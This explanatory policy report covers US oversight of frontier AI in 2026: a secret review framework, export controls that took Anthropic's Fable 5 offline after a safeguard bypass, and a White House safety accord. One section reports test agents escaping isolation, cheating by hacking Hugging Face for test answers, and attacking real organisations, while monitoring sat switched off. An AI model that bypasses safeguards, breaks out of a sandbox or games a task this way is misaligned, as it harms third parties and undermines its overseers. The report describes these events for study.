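Smaller developers have a more practical complaint, which is that they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that officials had not briefed would stay away for this reason. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the largest companies because they have seen the rules and everyone else has not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had the advantage of commenting on the draft.

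The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than those three, and Forlini's sources saw some smaller firms at the August meeting. Many developers may never need the rules, because their models are too weak to qualify. But a company whose next model might qualify does need them, because it has to plan its launch, security and contracts months ahead. Its larger rivals already know what the government will ask for.

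### Choosing the trusted partners

As with Project Glasswing, early access gives the chosen companies a head start over their competitors. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework could create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models first. The order states the purpose of early access but no criteria for choosing who receives it.

Government involvement could make the choice fairer than leaving it to a developer, which may favor its own large customers. Officials can consider whether a failure at a regional power company would harm more people than one at a well-protected technology firm. But without published criteria, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether its security was too weak or it lacked the right connections.

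The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write and publish the criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. This is probably the easiest of the proposed reforms to adopt. The government could, for instance, require partners to run essential services and be able to keep a model secure, without revealing anything about how it measures hacking ability. It could still keep the partners' names private, since thieves could use a public list to work out where to look for an unreleased model.

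### The exemption for open models

The framework excludes open-weight models, though the order's definition does not. The exclusion leaves out some of the models that worry officials in Washington most, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In July CAISI and AISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a long simulated attack.

In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. It depends on companies that want good relations with the American government, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The administration has instead considered issuing an official warning against using Chinese models and restricting their developers through the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade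 blacklist.

Hoefer's reply is convincing for Chinese developers but doesn't explain the exemption for American developers, who could submit open models before release just as they submit closed ones. A review before release may even be more useful for an open model, because the developer cannot add a filter or cut off access afterwards.

The administration may have wanted to protect American open-model developers from a burden that their Chinese competitors don't face. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of open models, took part in the August meetings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed-model companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese companies.

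Even American open-model developers may not benefit. Some told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Letting them submit models voluntarily would address this complaint without adding a requirement.

### Why make the review voluntary?

The administration set up a voluntary system quickly, going from an order to a framework in two months. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models in the three years after Altman testified to it in 2023. Altman had expected lawmakers to create a basic framework after that hearing, and said they had failed to partly because the technology was changing too fast. In June 2026, the realistic alternative to a voluntary review was therefore probably no new review.

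TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" because it would put critical infrastructure first and help fix weaknesses early. As with CAISI's agreements, developers may also be more open with officials who cannot punish them. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and internal tests. A company compelled to answer such questions might disclose as little as it legally could.

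The drawback is that the developer most likely to refuse may be the one whose model most needs testing. So far the largest American companies appear willing to take part. They have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but those reasons may change.

Ropes & Gray thinks a voluntary review with wide participation could gradually become the standard that customers, investors and courts expect. Sacks had feared something similar, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it has already happened. In June, ten weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview and within days of the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models. Companies knew this by the time they saw the framework in August.

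## The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers.

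### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking.

Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew about the release in advance. One said the company had told officials about it several times and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its launch, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

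Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

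The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly".

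Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available in any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, quotes the wording. The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. It therefore covered a French exchange student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers, but not permanent residents.

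The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States, and even a check that caught 99% of foreign users would have let some through.

Officials probably expected the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The reported 1 p.m. call supports this reading, since the government asked the company to take down both models before it sent a letter about foreigners. An official also said that the model had to stay locked down, possibly for a few weeks, until the government's own security was stronger, which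 is as much a reason to block American users as foreign ones.

### Does a prompt count as an export?

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

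The letter cited two legal provisions. The first is a regulation on items that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that such users might obtain the models. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this section. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, while the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including US allies.

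It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Sending a model's weights abroad probably would be, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. But a Fable 5 user in Paris sends prompts to a server and receives only the answers, not the weights. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in a 2016 rule it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

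Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. By the same reasoning, an answer should not count as a release of the model just because it could be used for distillation.

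Under another theory, the export is the model's dangerous answers. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes model outputs that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if its filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

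Legal experts differed on how serious these problems were. The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was "facially plausible" and stronger than the one behind the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as speech. The published text seems to support Bullock's view, since it showed that the military intelligence rule was a poor fit for a worldwide ban.

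### What Anthropic could do about the order

The letter explained how to apply for a licence but, according to Anthropic, did not detail the security concern, so it was hard for the company to know what an application would have to prove. Anthropic negotiated instead of applying, and sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June.

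A lawsuit was possible but difficult. The 2018 act exempts decisions under it from most of the general law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger would need narrower arguments, such as that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts and preparing to sell shares to the public. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, did sue, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

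Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick about these gaps in a list of twelve questions on 18 June, while the models were still offline (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies, and whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

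According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review because "is informed" letters did not require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but the provision on emerging technologies may still have required more. Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job.

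### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government has not published its evidence, so most of what is known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and people it consulted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models. Three weaker ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could check the results.

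Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Two days later it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, feared the restrictions would set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that he also said Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel for security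 flaws on request, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

Sacks described the same bypass as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test results unless officials had evidence that they did not share. The government could more reasonably have worried about what later bypasses would unlock. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the filters kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. If outside researchers could get past the filters within days, a more determined attacker might get much further. Tests on weaker models don't rule this out, because they show only that Amazon's results were harmless.

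That worry is less pressing because of how the filters work. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it said Amazon's technique had got only requests in this margin past the filters. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding one, but it accepted that someone probably would eventually.

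Fortune (2026) reported that some specialists gave the government the benefit of the doubt and thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable 5. The public evidence supports a milder criticism of Anthropic, that the bypass was real and needed a quick fix. Nothing published about the bypass justified taking the product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people.

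The episode also showed that developers and officials had no common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed score depends on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic had described it to officials as relatively simple.

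### How access returned

Commerce restored access in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again, but did not mention Fable 5. It made sense to restore Mythos 5 first, even though it was more powerful and had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

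On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited three commitments by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

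Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion in its lawsuit. The firm notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The commitments are vague, but Anthropic's announcement gives more detail. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for testing and research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses of those safeguards. Much of this expanded on work it had done with CAISI since 2024 under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic could have left that agreement without a penalty, but it could lose the right to sell its best models abroad if it breaks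 the new commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

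Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible. They later accepted a filter against one technique and a promise of cooperation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it gives little support to the order that Kessler said was based on a risk evaluation. However, CAISI has not published its view, and even unusually strong safeguards may be inadequate for a very capable model.

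### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to some users, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government the models and its plans beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, attributes the request to concerns in the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

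The government also had a say in choosing the customers. OpenAI said it sent officials customers' names and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (The Next Web) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government individually approved each one.

OpenAI's own tests did not place Sol in its top risk category for hacking. Sol found bugs in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some building blocks for attacks, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI said the release was phased partly because tests like these could not capture every way people might use the model. But it objected to government control over access as a "long-term default", saying such control kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It said it had agreed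 to the control because this was the best path to a wide release within weeks.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and late that night OpenAI announced that the models would launch publicly on 9 July. A White House official rejected the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted", the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

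### Does the United States have de facto licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalises those that act without it. No US law requires permission to release an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 says that its review process does not authorise such a requirement. Critics argue that one exists in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Roytburg and Nolan that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat of criminal penalties made a voluntary system coercive.

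Some of the best evidence for this comes from administration officials. In June one told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The next month Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make a less cooperative developer come forward under the voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Techopedia reports second-hand that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. Even without such a call, OpenAI had reason to be careful because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

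The evidence against the claim is weaker, but it shows that the system has limits. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a formal licence, and Commerce intervened only afterwards. Officials said they did not regard other existing models as comparable threats, so most developers could release models as before. The legal power might also fail in court. It covers only foreigners, so a developer that can verify nationality could keep serving Americans, though few large companies would give up their foreign customers to test this.

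On balance, the critics are right about the most capable closed models in the summer of 2026. A developer could release one without approval but risked losing the product within hours. Altman said that OpenAI "of course" took part in the optional review of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers still saw little real choice after the White House completed its framework in August.

An informal system can react faster than a statutory one. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Semafor that the department had addressed its concerns about Mythos in two weeks. But a company cannot prepare for criteria that nobody has written down, and its customers cannot tell whether a model they depend on will be available next month. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators warned that this uncertainty could push buyers towards Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked the administration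 to set public standards, state its legal authority for restricting models, and give companies a way to rebut or appeal a decision. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to depend less on American AI.

### Was Anthropic punished for its politics?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already very bad when Commerce sent its letter. Trump had called the company's staff "leftwing nut jobs" during the Pentagon dispute, and in April Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" before Congress. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) says that no other technology company faced such attacks from Trump's officials. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Trump. In a March message to staff, Amodei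 had said that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or praised him. He later apologised for the message's tone.

Some reactions to the June order add to the suspicion. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building". When Anthropic asked Moussouris to check the Amazon report, a former White House official mocked the choice because her profile on X showed her pronouns and a hat supporting Democrats. Models that could reproduce Amazon's results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed on the market without restrictions.

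Officials describe the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act, and the evidence supports part of this account. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and other companies were worried too. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when asked. According to Politico, as cited by Kahn, Bessent told Amodei that this was "a bad decision". Sacks praised the company's technical ability and said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Commerce did lift it 18 days later. An administration that wanted to cripple Anthropic could have left the order in place much longer.

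But "last resort" implies that officials had tried other options first, and they allowed very little time for that. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in the 90 minutes it says it was given, so in practice it could only withdraw the models or refuse.

The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. According to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This history weakens the claim that the bypass alone forced the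 government to act. It also weakens the claim that the restrictions were political revenge, because the NSA was worried about who could use the model.

OpenAI's experience is the closest thing to a comparison.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it did so | A licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | A request |
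| Who had access at first | Nobody, after the shutdown | About 20 partners |
| Time until general release | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

The administration asked OpenAI, a company it liked, to accept a real commercial cost, which would be odd if its only aim were to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI got gentler treatment. Some of the difference can be explained without favoritism, since a company can limit a release much more easily before launch than after it, and OpenAI agreed to the request. The comparison is also imperfect evidence of the administration's motives, because after the outcry over Fable 5, officials had a reason to restrain OpenAI as well, if only to show that they were not singling out Anthropic.

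When the order came out, Ball, a strong critic of the administration, wrote in a post quoted by the blog thezvi that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Evidence that has emerged since makes pure revenge unlikely. The more convincing explanation is that officials had a genuine security concern, knew too little about how serious the bypass was, and did not trust the company's assurance that it was minor. The earlier feud probably made them quicker to resort to an order and less willing to wait for a fix. Judge Rita Lin could examine officials' motives in the Pentagon case because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce records, but Commerce has not had to produce records about its June order.

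## Runaway agents, the White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late July 2026, a few weeks after Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. The White House responded in the autumn with a voluntary accord, a task force and a list of recommended practices.

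### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several models, with their safeguards reduced, could attack software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and worked together through unauthorised channels. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was safe.

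METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

The list of victims grew over the next two months. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. In early September it confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and left some 18,000 posts there. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and universities. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the third parties included the Securities and Exchange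 Commission (SEC), the Department of Education, and the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI.

Anthropic began checking its past tests two days after OpenAI's first announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each test, Claude was told to break into a simulated target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

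In the most serious case, Claude took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, Claude scanned about 9,000 possible targets and then broke into one company's web application.

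On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to give up on an impossible task, but a faulty setup kept the test running. The model then gained administrator access to an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

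The companies explain these events differently. Anthropic considers its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). OpenAI accepts that its models used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejects the popular description of OpenAI's agent as "rogue" and says it cheated to do what it was asked to do.

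The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Anthropic could have prevented much of the harm by checking that the test network was closed. OpenAI's network was supposed to be closed, but its agents found a way out, so OpenAI also has to train models to stop when a task seems impossible. Anthropic can't blame everything on the network either, because its Opus 4.7 model kept attacking after noting in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer research model stopped at that point, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

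### Who found out, and when

| Incident | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January | After the July review | 9 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. Hawkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* that OpenAI did not yet know its own models were responsible. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. The decisive alert came only on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs.

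OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the breach. It had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had been briefed by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, though it had not yet reached one of them when it went public. Its July account doesn't mention telling any government agency.

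Foreign governments may have waited longer for notice. In September, three House Democrats wrote to five AI companies that an OpenAI agent had reached confidential data in an Australian government health portal in June, and that OpenAI had not given timely notice. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that the lawmakers gave the companies until 2 October to list every such intrusion.

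OpenAI said in September that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing. In July, vulnerability disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris had said in the Otago Daily Times article *Maker of ChatGPT says AI agent went rogue, hacked startup* that neither developers nor government testers had working ways to contain an escaping agent, monitor it and warn those affected.

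### Danger before any release

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is tied to a model's release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the company would have had no occasion to submit it.

A government review of a released model may reveal little about how the model behaves inside the developer's laboratory. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release on 9 July. Around the same time, copies of Sol with reduced safeguards took part in the Hugging Face attack, and some copied private test data into a public dataset.

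OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that system was not running on these tests. A pre-release review usually examines safeguards like these that a developer plans to ship, but developers turn many of them off during capability tests.

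Moving the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. Britain's AISI had a similar problem in July, when agents in one of its exercises acted against real people and organisations online. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would not require companies to report incidents that happen during structured testing.

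OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and required monitoring of all tests that give tools to its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. According to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, his terms were that the executives press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. As the meeting ended, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg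 Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
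- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The first layer also includes a promise to keep models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", plainly a response to the summer's incidents. Because the Accord covers training, it applies to models that would never fall under the August framework, including research prototypes.

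The second and third layers could have helped OpenAI. An auditor who asked which tests had monitoring switched on would have found the gap, and a team with authority to act on the warnings from May might have stopped the tests. But none of the four layers involves telling the government or the victims when something goes wrong.

No regulator enforces these promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits of very different rigour. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might narrow the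 differences. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The Accord could still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, can act against companies that mislead the public. A company that announced an independent audit and never had one done might face a deception complaint. But the FTC would have to discover the failure first, and the four layers report only to the company's own board.

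### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, where the law allows. According to the order, the old name no longer describes what the most advanced systems can do. The order gave the administration 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition, and it imposes no duties on developers. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, so the government's new usage can easily mislead readers.

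Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He had held that post only since August, and had chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
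- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is also supposed to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. None of the four named members comes from Commerce, although CAISI's officials now report informally to a White House office. Michael's membership may worry Anthropic because of his part in the Pentagon dispute.

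Eastern Eye reports that the Force should report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. That date is uncertain because, according to El Cronista, Trump's post set no timeline. The post also did not specify the Force's powers, and no document released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord.

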